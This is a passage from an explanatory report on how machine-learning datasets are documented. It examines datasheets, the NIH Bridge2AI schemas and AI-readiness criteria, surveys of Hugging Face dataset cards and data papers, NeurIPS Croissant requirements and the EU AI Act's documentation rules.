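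The way the bioinformaticians labelled the samples is a more serious problem. One of the worked examples they received was a study of brain tissue from six people with epilepsy and nine without. The sample records listed the part of the brain but not the diagnosis, so Liu and colleagues labelled tissue from the hippocampus or temporal lobe as epilepsy and tissue from the parietal lobe as healthy. But according to the study's summary, the comparison samples came from the temporal or parietal lobe, so this rule would mislabel any temporal-lobe sample from the comparison group as epilepsy. Liu and colleagues checked that the rule produced the correct number of epilepsy samples, six, but this doesn't prove that it labelled the correct samples as epilepsy.

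Even with correct labels, a model could learn to recognise the brain region instead of the disease, because gene activity differs between regions, just as it could learn to recognise saliva. The comparison group also consisted of people having surgery for brain injuries, which could affect gene activity too. The datasheet warns that the selected genes depend on how people encoded the traits, but a user would have to read the paper's appendix to find this example. The datasheet also reports that the bioinformaticians had an agreement score of 94.73% for choosing relevant datasets, but this doesn't guarantee that their choices were correct, because people who follow the same instructions can make the same mistake.

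The second datasheet accompanies STimage-1K4M, a collection of microscope images of tissue with gene-activity measurements for small spots on each image. *Supplementary document for "STimage-1K4M"* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) answers all the general questions, but often very briefly. Chen, Zhou and colleagues describe where they found the data and who collected them, and link to the code they used to clean the labels. They report 1,149 images, but the sources they list add up to 1,151. They don't give the species, reference genome or sequencing depth.

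Their answers about people are the weakest. They answer "No" when asked whether anyone could be identified, without mentioning any test. They also answer "No" when asked about sensitive data, although the question's examples include health and genetic data. GenomeWeb's report is about measurements from single cells, so it doesn't prove that anyone could identify the people in this collection, but it makes an unexplained "No" hard to accept.

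Chen and colleagues answer the questions about notice, consent and withdrawal with "Not applicable" because they took the data from public sources and had no contact with the participants. The questions still apply, since somebody collected the tissue. If Chen and colleagues hadn't checked, they could have written "The original studies were responsible for consent, and we did not check what participants agreed to". Users would then have known to check the original studies before training a model on the data.

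## What happened when a large biomedical programme adopted datasheets?

Bridge2AI (Bridge to Artificial Intelligence) is a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) programme that pays for new biomedical datasets and develops standards for describing them. It does this because most existing biomedical data are unsuitable for machine learning, according to CFDE's *Bridge to Artificial Intelligence (Bridge2AI)*, a page on an NIH data portal. The programme chose datasheets and Healthsheets as its templates at the start, partly because of NIH requirements. It still uses Gebru and colleagues' questions but has turned them into fields that software can read, and language models now draft many of the answers.

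### Four projects with little in common

Each of the programme's four data projects involves several institutions. The releases below are the ones Clark, Caufield and colleagues (2026) evaluated in *AI-readiness Criteria for Biomedical Data*.

| Project | What it collects | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care (CHoRUS) | Patient records, notes, scans and heart traces from 15 medical centres | Data manifest, April 2026 |
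| Cell maps (CM4AI) | Images, protein measurements and gene activity from laboratory cell lines | Beta release, October 2025 |
| Voice (Bridge2AI-Voice) | Voice recordings and health questionnaires | Version 3.0.0, 2025 |
| Type 2 diabetes (AI-READI) | 13 types of measurement, from retinal images to the temperature in people's homes | Version 3.0.0, 2025 |

One questionnaire was unlikely to suit all four projects. The intensive-care project adds records as they arrive, and approved users analyse them inside a secure computer system. Gebru and colleagues had no procedure for datasets that change constantly like this. The cell-map project studies cells in their normal state and after deliberately disturbing them, so it has much more to report about experiments than about recruiting patients.

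The voice project had more than 16,000 recordings from 442 people when Caufield and colleagues described it. Its first release left out the raw audio to protect participants' privacy. The diabetes project plans to recruit 4,000 people, in roughly equal numbers for each stage of the disease, according to *A Manual of Procedures for the Generation of the AI-Ready and Exploratory Atlas for Diabetes Insights (AI-READI) Database*. Because its dataset is so large, the team also offers a 180 GB sample from 100 participants, which the FAIR Data Innovations Hub encourages users to try before downloading the rest.

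### From 50 questions to 272 fields

The programme's standards group first translated Gebru and colleagues' questions directly into a LinkML schema. Later, with the projects' encouragement, it wrote a separate schema for the data each project collects. The separate schemas are more relevant to each project, but they make it harder to search or compare the datasets together. Caufield and colleagues list a common description for all four projects as future work.

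The diabetes team also completed a full Healthsheet. Heinke and colleagues, from that team, say they chose it because it focuses on health, and that they knew little about the alternatives or how widely people used them. Caufield and colleagues call the task "laborious" but expect later Healthsheets to go faster. That seems likely for new versions of the same dataset, because the answers about purpose and funding would barely change, but another project would have to start almost from scratch. The cell-map and voice projects tried to avoid the work by generating Croissant files from metadata they already had.

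Meanwhile, Bridge2AI's general schema, the *Datasheets for Datasets Schema*, grew to 272 distinct fields, adding sections on ethics, human subjects and data governance to the original seven parts. This partly reverses Gebru and colleagues' decision to spread the ethical questions across the datasheet, so people filling in the form may again be tempted to skip a whole section.

The programme has since produced a shorter version with about 95 fields. Bridge2AI's *D4D-Core Schema* recommends it as the starting point for new datasheets, because people can realistically complete it by hand or with help from AI. Software can convert the short version to an RO-Crate and back without losing information, whereas converting the full version may lose some fields. The short version still has nearly twice as many fields as the original datasheet has questions, though each field usually covers less than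 a question does.

Federal policy may also affect the form. An earlier version of the web page for Bridge2AI's *data-sheets-schema* carried a notice that the project was under review for possible changes to comply with Executive Order 14168. That order, issued in January 2025, directs US federal agencies to record sex as male or female and to stop asking about gender identity. The notice doesn't name any field, but Healthsheet and the STANDING Together recommendations both call for dataset creators to explain how they recorded such details.

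The programme now produces datasheets in several ways. GPT-5 wrote some of those on Bridge2AI's *D4D Examples* page from collections of project documents, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote others. The page recommends a third set, for which experts checked information that AI had extracted. In early 2026, only the intensive-care project lacked a checked datasheet, but by May the programme listed one for all four projects. The page gives no error rate for any of the methods, so readers can't tell how much the checking improved the drafts.

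### A datasheet for the diabetes data

Bridge2AI's *Flagship Dataset of Type 2 Diabetes from the AI-READI Project* (2024) is a datasheet for version 2.0.0 of the diabetes data. The programme generated it in August 2025, nine months after releasing the data. The datasheet covers 1,067 participants, gives the exact start and end dates of data collection, and names the funder, grant and kinds of device. It also gives the location of the previous version.

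Some of the other answers are less helpful. The answer on existing uses reports 12,603 views, three citations and 539 approved requests for access. These figures measure interest in the data but don't show what anyone has done with them. The answer on processing reads "Processing of the data was automated + custom", which would be true of almost any large dataset. The answer on discouraged uses describes anything other than research on type 2 diabetes as "implicitly discouraged", although users must agree to do only that research. Someone who read only this answer might think that other uses were unwise but allowed.

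The breakdown of participants is the most useful part. It includes the number of people at each stage of diabetes in the recommended training, validation and test sets. (Developers use a validation set to compare versions of a model before the final test.)

| Diabetes status or treatment | Training | Validation | Test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No diabetes | 292 | 47 | 41 | 380 |
| Lifestyle | 162 | 33 | 39 | 234 |
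| Oral medication | 235 | 40 | 36 | 311 |
| Insulin | 58 | 40 | 42 | 140 |
| Sum | 747 | 160 | 158 | 1,065 |

People on insulin make up 8% of the training set and 27% of the test set. Putting many of them in the test set makes sense, because a handful would give an unreliable estimate of how well a model works for them. But a developer should know that the model will have only 58 such people to learn from. The field for explaining how the creators sampled participants is also blank. Bridge2AI's *AI READI (Claude Code Synthesized)*, one of the model-written datasheets, does better by warning that enrolment is still under way and that interim releases may not be balanced.

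The datasheet doesn't include the totals in the bottom row, which reveal a small discrepancy. Counted by sex or ethnic group, the test set has 160 people and the whole dataset has 1,067, but both totals are two lower when counted by diabetes status. Perhaps nobody recorded the status of two participants, or someone mistyped a number, but the field for missing information is blank. A program could easily have caught this if each count had its own numeric field, but the counts are all in lines of text, which the schema treats as prose.

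The creators removed sex and ethnicity from the individual records and published only totals. A developer can therefore see that 291 participants are Black but can't measure how well a model works for them. The datasheet doesn't mention a way round this, but the one Claude wrote lists sex, race and ethnicity among the controlled-access data, so a developer who read it would know to apply for them.

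In the datasheet's main record, 46 of the 73 fields are blank. Many of these don't matter, such as the file compression method, but some do, including the fields for labelling, maintainers and ethical review. An NIH-funded study that recruits patients almost certainly had an ethical review, so the ethical review field is probably blank because nobody copied the information into the form. Readers can't be sure, because a blank could also mean that there was no review or that the question didn't apply.

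### The seven criteria for AI-ready data

A datasheet is only a small part of what the programme expects from its projects. Clark and colleagues divide AI-readiness into seven criteria with 28 sub-criteria, and one sub-criterion is to supply a datasheet adapted to the field, in both machine-readable and human-readable form. They suggest Healthsheet only as a possible supplement.

The least familiar of the seven, "pre-model explainability", means documenting the data before anyone trains a model, well enough that people can later make sense of the model's predictions.

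| Criterion | What a datasheet can record | What needs other work |
|---|---|---|
| FAIRness | Permanent identifier, licence, where to find the data | Depositing the data and converting them to standard formats |
| Provenance | Sources, processing steps, the people responsible | Linking each file to the data and software that produced it |
| Characterization | Meaning of the data, known biases, quality checks | Calculating statistics, running the checks, writing a data dictionary |
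| Pre-model explainability | Suitable and unsuitable uses | Computing checksums so that users can detect altered files |
| Ethics | Ethical review, consent, terms of access | Carrying out the review, protecting privacy, controlling access |
| Sustainability | Who keeps the data and for how long | Securing a stable archive and people to govern it |
| Computability | File formats, recommended training and test sets | Making the data usable on different computer systems |

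The cell-map project puts raw sequencing reads in one public archive, processed gene-activity files in a second, combined results in a third and finished maps in a fourth. A datasheet could describe this arrangement in a paragraph, but a researcher needs links between the individual files to trace a suspicious result back to the experiment behind it. The project supplies these provenance links in its RO-Crates.

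The criteria also set standards, whereas a datasheet only records facts. A hospital that gave its dataset's licence as CC0, a public-domain dedication with no conditions on reuse, would fully answer Gebru and colleagues' question about licensing. But Clark and colleagues consider CC0 "highly inappropriate" for biomedical data because it doesn't preserve provenance and leaves creators with no conditions to enforce.

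Some sub-criteria, though, require little more than a description. Creators meet the one on security if they "specify" the requirements for storing and accessing the data, such as controlled access. A project could do this in one sentence and still have poor security.

Clark and colleagues evaluated all four datasets by marking each sub-criterion as present or absent, then calculating the percentage present for each of the seven criteria. Pre-model explainability has three sub-criteria, so a dataset that lacked only a datasheet would score 67% on it. Characterization has five, so a dataset that lacked only an account of possible biases would score 80%. This method makes gaps easy to see, but it gives a thorough account of bias the same score as a perfunctory one. The evaluators came from the programme that wrote the criteria and created the datasets, and they describe their scoring spreadsheet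 as "subjective".

Part of the scoring is automatic. The programme's FAIRSCAPE software packages data and metadata as RO-Crates and generates a readable datasheet from the metadata. Gebru and colleagues wanted creators to think through a datasheet as they wrote it, but FAIRSCAPE assembles it from information entered elsewhere. According to FAIRSCAPE's *Datasheet Property Reference*, some of the same metadata fields are also used to score ethics and sustainability. Software can check that the governance committee field contains a name, but it can't check whether the committee has met.

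Al Manir, Levinson and colleagues (2025) report in *FAIRSCAPE* that the software supports 27 of the 28 sub-criteria, which would leave one, but then promise to add "the remaining six". Either way, support means that the software can handle the information, and each project still has to provide it.

### Are computable templates more reproducible?

Caufield and colleagues conclude from the programme's experience that fully computable templates are more reproducible than written guidelines alone. Representatives of the four projects met between July 2024 and January 2025 to discuss how they created metadata and which tools they used. The report on those meetings doesn't describe any trial comparing the two approaches on the same dataset.

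The conclusion is plausible for the mechanical part of the work. A program given the same metadata should produce the same datasheet each time, whereas two people will word theirs differently. Bridge2AI has also tried to make its use of language models repeatable. For the Claude datasheets, it fixes the model version, turns off random variation in the model's wording, and records the exact documents and instructions. It reports that running the process twice on the same documents gives identical output.

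But identical outputs can all contain the same mistake, and people may still interpret fixed fields differently. For example, Croissant's "publisher" field is computable, but Arda and colleagues' volunteers disagreed about what it meant.

The diabetes data would be good for testing the claim because they have both a Healthsheet written by people and datasheets written by two models. Someone could compare the answers with each other and with the project's records, then count the errors and omissions in each. The models may have had the Healthsheet among their source documents, so a fair test would need to run them again without it.

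## How many datasets are documented this way, and how completely?

The large surveys so far have counted looser forms of documentation, such as description pages on data-sharing sites and journal articles about datasets, rather than datasheets themselves. Some measure whether documentation exists, some whether its fields are filled in, and a few whether the answers are informative. If a hospital wrote "various" as its labelling method, its dataset would count as documented and the field as complete, but a developer still wouldn't know how the data were labelled.

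### Dataset cards on Hugging Face

Hugging Face calls a dataset's description page its dataset card. The site's template has five sections: description, structure, creation, considerations for use, and additional information such as the licence. It has places for biases, sensitive information and the people who labelled the data, but none specifically for consent, ethical review, workers' pay or the dataset's upkeep. Even a fully completed card can therefore leave out much of what a datasheet contains.

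In *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets*, Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues (2023) found that 28.48% of the 6,758 datasets on Hugging Face had a card with any content in July 2022. Two of the researchers read a random sample of 321 cards. They found some content in 68% of the entries under description, compared with 17% of those on how the dataset was created and 9% of those on considerations for use. Only 12% of the cards had information about who labelled the data, and 41% covered the licence.

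Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, repeated the count in March 2023, when the site had 24,065 datasets. Of these, 58.2% had a card file, but nearly half of those files were empty, so 7,433 datasets (30.9%) had a card with text. Of the cards for the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86.0% had all five sections filled in, compared with 7.9% of the non-empty cards for datasets that nobody had downloaded.

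Even in the top 100, the section on considerations for use, which covers biases and limitations, made up only 2.1% of the text. Length is a crude measure, since one sentence about a faulty scanner can matter more than a page of column names. Yang and colleagues also searched by program for the template's exact section titles, which would have missed the same information under other headings.

These figures are out of date. According to Arda and colleagues, Hugging Face has more than 500,000 public datasets, about 20 times as many as when Yang and colleagues counted them. A more recent figure, which covers only datasets in use, comes from *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) traced datasets on Hugging Face to the models trained on them and then to software that loads those models. Of the 3,338 datasets they identified as of August 2025,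 34.7% had no README, the file that serves as the card. The other 65.3% had one, but it may have contained little.

Yang and colleagues also found that datasets with cards accounted for 95.0% of all downloads. This differs from Jewitt and colleagues' result mostly because the two studies counted different things. Jewitt and colleagues counted every dataset once, whereas 82 datasets made up 80% of the downloads, so the download figure largely reflects how well a few famous datasets are documented. A famous dataset will almost certainly have a card, but someone who needs scans of a rare disease will probably be looking among less popular datasets, which are less likely to have one.

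Jewitt and colleagues also show that a completed field can lack information users need. They examined 1,015 datasets whose creators had labelled them with one of three common permissive licences, which allow almost any reuse as long as the licence text and copyright notice stay with the data. Only 3.5% included the full licence text, and 2.3% had both the text and a notice naming the rights holder. With only the label, users can look up the standard terms, but they can't tell whose copyright notice they have to keep. A survey that only checked for a licence label would still count the field as complete.

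### Do models name the data they were trained on?

Two studies measured how many models on Hugging Face come with information about their datasets. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, published in July 2026, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman used a program to generate an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a model's components, for each of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. The records for 39.35% of the models contained dataset information. Jewitt and colleagues, who started from all 1.92 million models on the site at the time of their study, found that only 7.1% declared their training datasets.

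Neither percentage measures datasheet use, because a model's developers can name a dataset that has no documentation or give a name that doesn't lead to a dataset. Jewitt and colleagues collected 12,514 different dataset names from model records and could match only 10,193 of them to datasets on the site, leaving nearly a fifth unmatched.

Erfan and colleagues' other results need more caution, because some of them probably reflect the program's limitations more than what developers documented. The field for intended use was empty for all 97,940 models, most likely because the program failed to pick up this information from the cards. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues found a section on intended use in 52.4% of the model cards they read, although many of those sections were blank. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that roughly 60% of 100 model cards covered uses for which the model was unsuitable.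 Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the program's extraction rules may have affected which fields appeared.

The overall completeness score also overstates how much developers documented. The average was 54.31 out of 100, but 20 of those points were for required fields, such as the file format and serial number, which the program always produced, even for a model whose developers had documented nothing. The description field was filled in for 99.99% of the records, but only 211 of them (0.22%) had a description that went beyond placeholder text.

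### Papers that describe datasets

Scientists often document their data in a data paper, a journal article about a dataset rather than a discovery. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data Papers* (Giner-Miguelez, Gómez and Cabot, 2024) examined 4,041 data papers published in *Scientific Data* and *Data in Brief* between 2015 and mid-2023. Gene-activity sequencing and medical imaging were the most common subjects. The researchers used a language model to extract the information and recorded whether each paper covered each documentation topic, however briefly.

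Nearly all the papers described recommended uses (97.2%) and how the creators collected the data (97.4%), both of which the journals request in their guidelines. Only 8.14% gave limits on how far the data generalise or named uses to avoid, though the share giving limits rose from 3.3% in 2016 to 12.35% in 2022. Only 17 papers (0.42%) included a plan for maintaining the data. Of the papers on data about people, only 12.35% discussed bias, privacy or similar concerns.

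The limits that papers did report could be very useful. According to one paper on a dataset for recognising movements, two participants with amputations had fewer electrodes than the others because there wasn't enough room, and three stopped early because they were tired. Someone training software to control an artificial hand would want to know both facts and could not easily guess them from the recordings.

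The language model may have missed some of these statements. *Using Large Language Models to Enrich the Documentation of Datasets* (2024), which introduced the extraction method, tested it on 12 data papers that people had described by hand. If those 12 were typical, only about one of them would have stated any limits on generalisation, which is too few to measure how often the method misses such statements. The large gaps between topics are probably real, but the figures are not precise enough to justify decimal places.

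A newer count comes from Arda and colleagues' test of language models, which used 602 papers about popular machine-learning datasets. On average, a paper had information for 19.2 of the 30 Croissant fields, or 64.0%. Papers on question-answering tests had information for the most fields, averaging 21.0, and papers on robotics data had the fewest, averaging 17.7. The average was 21.7 for the 102 papers with checked answers and 18.7 for the rest.

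Part of that gap comes from the instructions for one field, which records whether a dataset is still being updated. The people checking the answers had to decide this for every paper, so they always filled it in. The language model filled it in only when the paper mentioned updates, which happened in 7.8% of the unchecked papers. This field accounts for almost a third of the three-field difference between the two sets, but that share doesn't reflect how well the creators wrote their papers.

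The choice of documents and definitions can make an even bigger difference, as the results for three topics show. The last column is based on the 88 checked papers that Arda and colleagues used to test their systems.

| Topic | Dataset cards (Lang Oreamuno and colleagues) | Data papers (Giner-Miguelez and colleagues) | Papers on popular machine-learning datasets (Arda and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
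| Uses | 43% | 97.2% | 100% |
| Limits | 9% | 8.14% | 97% |
| Upkeep | Not in the template | 0.42% | 49% |

The studies measured different things, so their figures don't show that machine-learning researchers are 12 times as candid about limits as other scientists. Arda and colleagues counted any limitation of the dataset, such as its small size. Giner-Miguelez and colleagues asked where the data would stop being valid, which is harder to answer and often matters more to a hospital. The figure for dataset cards combines limitations with biases and social impact. Arda and colleagues also chose popular datasets with papers, so their results are weak evidence about the hundreds of thousands of other datasets on Hugging Face.

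### Medical datasets

There is no comparable count for biomedical data as a whole. Bottomly and colleagues, who designed the shorter Biomedical Data Manifest, think that almost no public biomedical datasets have a datasheet or similar document unless their creators built them for machine learning. The examples so far fit this pattern. The Bridge2AI diabetes data and the GenoTEX benchmark, which both have datasheets, were meant for AI from the start. MIMIC-III began as hospital records, and its Healthsheet was written by people who had not created the dataset.

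Two audits in 2026 examined medical imaging datasets, many of which were built for machine learning. *VIDS* (Muthu and Shalen, April 2026) proposed a standard for organising and describing such datasets, then scored four well-known ones against 22 requirements.

| Dataset | Contents | Overall score | Provenance | Quality documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIDC-IDRI | 1,018 chest CT scans | 27% | 1 out of 5 | 1 out of 2 |
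| BraTS | Brain MRI scans of tumours | 39% | 0.5 out of 5 | 1 out of 2 |
| CheXpert | 224,316 chest X-rays | 20% | 0 out of 5 | 0 out of 2 |
| Medical Segmentation Decathlon | 2,633 training cases for ten tasks | 30% | 0 out of 5 | 0 out of 2 |
| Average | | 29% | 8% | 25% |

Provenance here means who labelled each image, their qualifications, the tool, the date and whether anyone reviewed the work. Gaps in this information matter, but Muthu and Shalen were scoring other people's datasets against their own new standard, which favours datasets that follow it. For example, one of the 22 requirements is a marker file identifying the dataset's format, which older datasets had no reason to include.

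Information that software couldn't read earned only half a mark, even if it was complete, so a hospital that fully answered every provenance question in a prose datasheet would score 50%. LIDC-IDRI's creators lost marks for describing their labelling procedure in a paper and for keeping the radiologists anonymous. The scoring also suits CheXpert slightly badly, because software took its labels from radiologists' reports and there was no human labeller whose qualifications the creators could have listed. They could still have recorded the software and the date for each label.

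Muthu and Shalen then converted 100 of the LIDC-IDRI scans to their format, and this version passed all 21 of the standard's automatic checks. They improved the dataset by calculating how closely the radiologists' outlines of each growth matched and by adding recommended training and test sets. But they couldn't recover the radiologists' names, so the field for the labeller reads "LIDC-IDRI Radiologist Panel". They acknowledge this, and also that the standard enforces documentation, not quality. A dataset can therefore get full marks for provenance even if its users can't tell which radiologist drew which outline.

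The other audit used TRAM-AI, a 14-item checklist that a panel of 33 experts developed and published in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* in October. According to Yesil (2026), in *New Checklist Finds Public Imaging Datasets Often Unusable*, a news summary of that paper, the researchers tried the checklist on ten public datasets:

- 90% met the items on using a trusted repository, removing identifying details and linking files to individual patients.
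- 30% had standard markers showing which records belong in the training and test sets.
- 10% had an automatic way to check that the archive was intact.

Only ten datasets were checked, so each one accounts for 10% and a different selection could easily change these figures. The word "unusable" in the headline is also too strong. Without an automatic check, a developer may not notice a damaged file, but most of the files are probably fine. The checklist is more about how a dataset is packaged than about what a datasheet records, so a dataset could pass every item above without any record of who labelled it or whom it represents.

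### Are popular datasets better documented because they are popular?

Yang and colleagues' figures of 86.0% and 7.9% could mean that complete cards bring in users, since people are more likely to try a dataset if they can see what it contains. But having many users could also lead creators to complete their cards, because creators whose dataset has thousands of users get more questions about it and have more reason to write the answers down.

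A third possibility is that something else accounts for both the users and the card. A well-funded team with a published paper will attract attention and can copy much of the card from the paper. Erfan and colleagues found a similar pattern among models, where 64.93% of those with a link to a paper had dataset information, compared with 35.35% of those without.

An invented example shows how strong the resulting link can be. Suppose that 1,000 datasets come with a paper and 9,000 don't. Those with a paper get 1,000 downloads each and the others get 10, whether or not they have a complete card. Creators complete the card for 80% of the datasets with a paper and 10% of the rest. The average number of downloads is then:

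- complete card: (800 × 1,000 + 900 × 10) ÷ 1,700 ≈ 476
- incomplete card: (200 × 1,000 + 8,100 × 10) ÷ 8,300 ≈ 34

Datasets with complete cards get 14 times as many downloads, although in this example the cards have no effect at all.

The link may also be weaker than the two extremes suggest. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues compared the more downloaded half of their 321 dataset cards with the less downloaded half and found no significant difference in how complete the sections were. This is compatible with Yang and colleagues' result, because their top 100 made up little more than 1% of all the cards with text. A random sample of 321 would include only about four of these, so the top 100 could be far better documented without affecting the comparison much. Both teams also used a single snapshot of the site, so they couldn't tell whether the cards or the downloads came first.

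## Who requires datasheets, and does anyone check them?

Almost nobody requires the exact datasheet that Gebru and colleagues designed, but several conferences, journals, funders and laws require some of its contents. The European Union's AI Act uses the word "datasheets" but provides no template. Most checks establish only that somebody has filled in a field.

### A template without an owner

A technical standard normally has an organisation that maintains it, numbered versions and a test of whether something conforms. For Croissant, MLCommons publishes the specification, version 1.1 is current, and software can reject a faulty file. The datasheet has no equivalent of any of these. Gebru and colleagues expected their questions to evolve, and the questions have since evolved separately in Healthsheet, DAIMS, the Bridge2AI schema and others, with no official list.

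Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2025), in *Datasheets Aren't Enough*, correctly object that the datasheet has no measure of data quality. But their list of its seven sections wrongly includes legal and ethical considerations, a section that Gebru and colleagues deleted before publication, and omits the section on uses.

Authors can also drop questions and still call the result a datasheet, because there is no test of conformity. In *Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens*, Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues examined 25 datasets published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Six had no datasheet or similar document. Among the other 19, some authors had altered the standard template and lost essential details, and some had given ambiguous or unverifiable answers. Although the template is widely cited, any obligation to use it has to come from elsewhere.

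### What NeurIPS asks of authors

NeurIPS opened a separate track for dataset papers in 2021. The first call for papers required documentation and recommended datasheets as one way to write it (NeurIPS, 2021). Authors also had to accept responsibility for any violation of rights. The track's instructions no longer mention datasheets.

| Year | What authors of a new dataset had to supply | Place of the datasheet |
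|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Documentation, a licence, a hosting and maintenance plan | One of four recommended formats |
| 2024 | The same, plus a link to a Croissant file | One of five recommended formats |
| 2025 | A Croissant file, and data that reviewers can open | Not mentioned |
| 2026 | A Croissant file with eight compulsory responsible-AI fields | Not mentioned |

The 2024 rules were the closest the conference came to requiring a structured questionnaire. In its criteria for judging datasets, NeurIPS (2024) asked for documentation "via structured templates (e.g. TODO)", where "TODO" was evidently a placeholder that nobody had replaced with the name of a template.

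A year later, NeurIPS (2025) asked authors to put new datasets on one of four hosting sites, or on a site of their own if the data needed it. The four sites generate a Croissant file automatically, so an author could meet the metadata requirement without answering any questions about consent or bias. According to Arda and colleagues, 16% of authors surveyed after acceptance still reported difficulties with submission, mainly with hosting the data and creating the Croissant file.

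For 2026, authors have to do some of the writing themselves. The hosting sites don't fill in the eight new fields that NeurIPS (2026) made compulsory:

- limitations of the data
- known or suspected biases
- personal or sensitive information
- uses for which the data are valid
- effects on society
- whether any of the data are synthetic
- source datasets
- how people or software collected, processed and labelled the data

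*Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026), written by the track's chairs, presents the requirements as a minimal set that should reduce misuse and misleading conclusions.

None of the eight fields is specifically for funding, consent, ethical review or upkeep. The conference's general checklist for papers covers ethical review and crowdworkers' pay, but those answers stay with the paper, while the Croissant file is meant to stay with the dataset permanently. The new fields also partly duplicate what authors already report. Most papers in Arda and colleagues' collection described uses and limitations, but few gave collection dates. NeurIPS includes these dates in a broad field on how the data came about, so an author can fill in that field without giving them.

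NeurIPS (2026) normally requires that anyone can get the data without a personal request, but it makes an exception for sensitive medical data. It accepts controlled access if this is necessary for the public good and an established procedure will quickly answer requests from a large section of the public. The organisers also check that procedure. A hospital that decides case by case who may see its scans would probably not qualify.

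NeurIPS is strict by the standards of its field. When Winata and colleagues surveyed other conferences in 2025, two of the largest, ICML and ICLR, required no datasheet or checklist for dataset papers. The main computer-vision conferences did not seem to promote them either. Language conferences encouraged them, and the speech conference Interspeech had its own checklist.

### What the checks catch

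NeurIPS first checks a Croissant file with an automated validator, which tests whether the file is valid JSON, follows the Croissant schema, includes the required responsible-AI fields, and loads its records in a reasonable time. The loading test can expose broken files and dead links, but the test for the responsible-AI fields can't distinguish a careful account of bias from "None known". Jain and colleagues' sample file for ROOTS, with another dataset's biases pasted into it, would pass that test.

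Reviewers could catch such an answer, but the 2026 rules tell authors only that reviewers will check the information "for its presence". The older review form asked reviewers whether there was "sufficient detail" on collection, maintenance and responsible use, but left them to decide what was sufficient.

The best evidence on what reviewers let through comes from *The State of Data Curation at NeurIPS* (Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues, 2024). In the last round of the study, two assessors read the documentation for 30 datasets that the track had published after peer review from 2021 to 2023, ten from each year. They marked it pass or fail on 18 points, such as the dataset's purpose, how people labelled the data and whom the data represent. The best dataset passed on 86% of the points and the worst on 39%.

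The marking was a little harsh. Every dataset failed on two points, because none came with a figure for the environmental impact of creating it or a statement of how the authors' own position had shaped it. An otherwise perfect dataset would have scored 89%, and the best one lost only one more mark, from one of its two assessors. All 30 had a stated purpose, and the pass rate was 93% for collection, processing and labelling, so the low scores don't mean that authors failed to describe how they made the data.

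Bhardwaj and colleagues also found that the median score fell from 78% for 2021 to 61% for 2023, and that the number of datasets with a datasheet or similar document fell from eight out of ten to five out of ten. A gap of that size would appear by chance about a third of the time if nothing had changed. They contrast the scores with rules that became stricter after 2021, but the page for the 2021 call already lists open formats, long-term preservation and structured metadata. It is safer to conclude that documentation showed no sign of improving than that it got worse.

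In the trial on 25 datasets, three assessors with the same written criteria disagreed on 32% of the ratings in the training round. One assessor failed a dataset on whether it would work with other software, while another gave it full marks. Disagreement fell to 7% by the last round, after Bhardwaj and colleagues had rewritten the criteria and the assessors had discussed their differences. Conference reviewers with a single broad question and no training probably agree less often than these assessors did.

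Bhardwaj and colleagues propose a dedicated documentation reviewer, at first only for flagged papers. Once they had practice, assessors took about an hour per assessment. In 2021, the track had 548 reviewers for 484 submissions, so an extra hour on every paper would have added about 53 minutes of work per reviewer. Training reviewers is therefore a bigger obstacle than finding the time.

Winata and colleagues propose that a language model score each paper against a rubric and point reviewers to the relevant passages. They don't intend the model to replace expert judgement, which is wise because even the best system Arda and colleagues tested made many mistakes at the simpler task of extracting the answers.

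### Journals and funders

Data journals require a description of the data but not a datasheet. *Scientific Data* has a "Technical Validation" section, where authors present evidence that their data are sound. Referees can ask for more evidence. This section resembles an electronic component's datasheet more than most of Gebru and colleagues' questions do.

Authors seem to document mostly what the journal or conference asks for. The journal papers in Giner-Miguelez and colleagues' study documented uses and collection methods best, and the journals request both. The preprint of that study, *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024), also examined 232 dataset papers from NeurIPS. Of these, 65.08% stated limits on how far the data generalise, compared with 8.14% of the journal papers. Bias, privacy and similar concerns were discussed in 58.36% of the NeurIPS papers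 and 12.35% of the journal papers.

Some of the difference must come from the subject. People who publish at NeurIPS expect others to train models on their data, while a biologist describing a set of tissue samples may not. But the difference is so large that the conference's instructions probably explain part of it.

Funders usually ask for a plan. Since January 2023, the NIH has required most applicants whose research will generate scientific data to submit a plan for managing and sharing that data. Applicants write it before they collect anything, which is when Gebru and colleagues wanted dataset creators to read their questions. But applicants are only promising documentation at that stage, so a funder that wants the finished documentation has to make it part of the project, as the NIH did with Bridge2AI.

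### "Datasheets" in European law

The AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk AI systems, which include software for screening job applicants and many medical devices. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires this documentation to include, where relevant, "the data requirements in terms of datasheets describing the training methodologies and ...". The datasheets must also describe the training datasets.

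These datasheets must cover the provenance, scope and main characteristics of the data, how the provider obtained and selected them, and how people labelled and cleaned them. This includes a good part of what "Datasheets for Datasets" asks about composition, collection and processing. But the annex doesn't define a datasheet or provide a template, and the item doesn't mention funding, workers' pay, consent or maintenance. The item also covers training methods, which an ordinary datasheet doesn't.

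The duty falls on the provider, meaning the company or other body that puts the AI system on the market under its own name, rather than on the dataset's creator. If a company trains a pneumonia detector on scans that a university released five years ago, the company has to explain how the university selected them. It may be unable to if the university kept no record.

This duty gives the public no right to see the documentation. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, the documentation is for national authorities and notified bodies, the organisations that assess certain products before sale. A hospital that buys the system gets separate instructions for use, but the patients in the scans receive neither document. The appliedAI Institute's *Data documentation*, a guide for engineers, notes that these instructions should include appropriate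 information about the training and test data.

Medical devices could face a serious check. When a device needs outside assessment, the notified body examines the documentation and can get access to the training data if it needs to. It could then compare the datasheet with the data and refuse to certify the device. For most other high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, providers assess themselves, and an authority may ask for the documents later.

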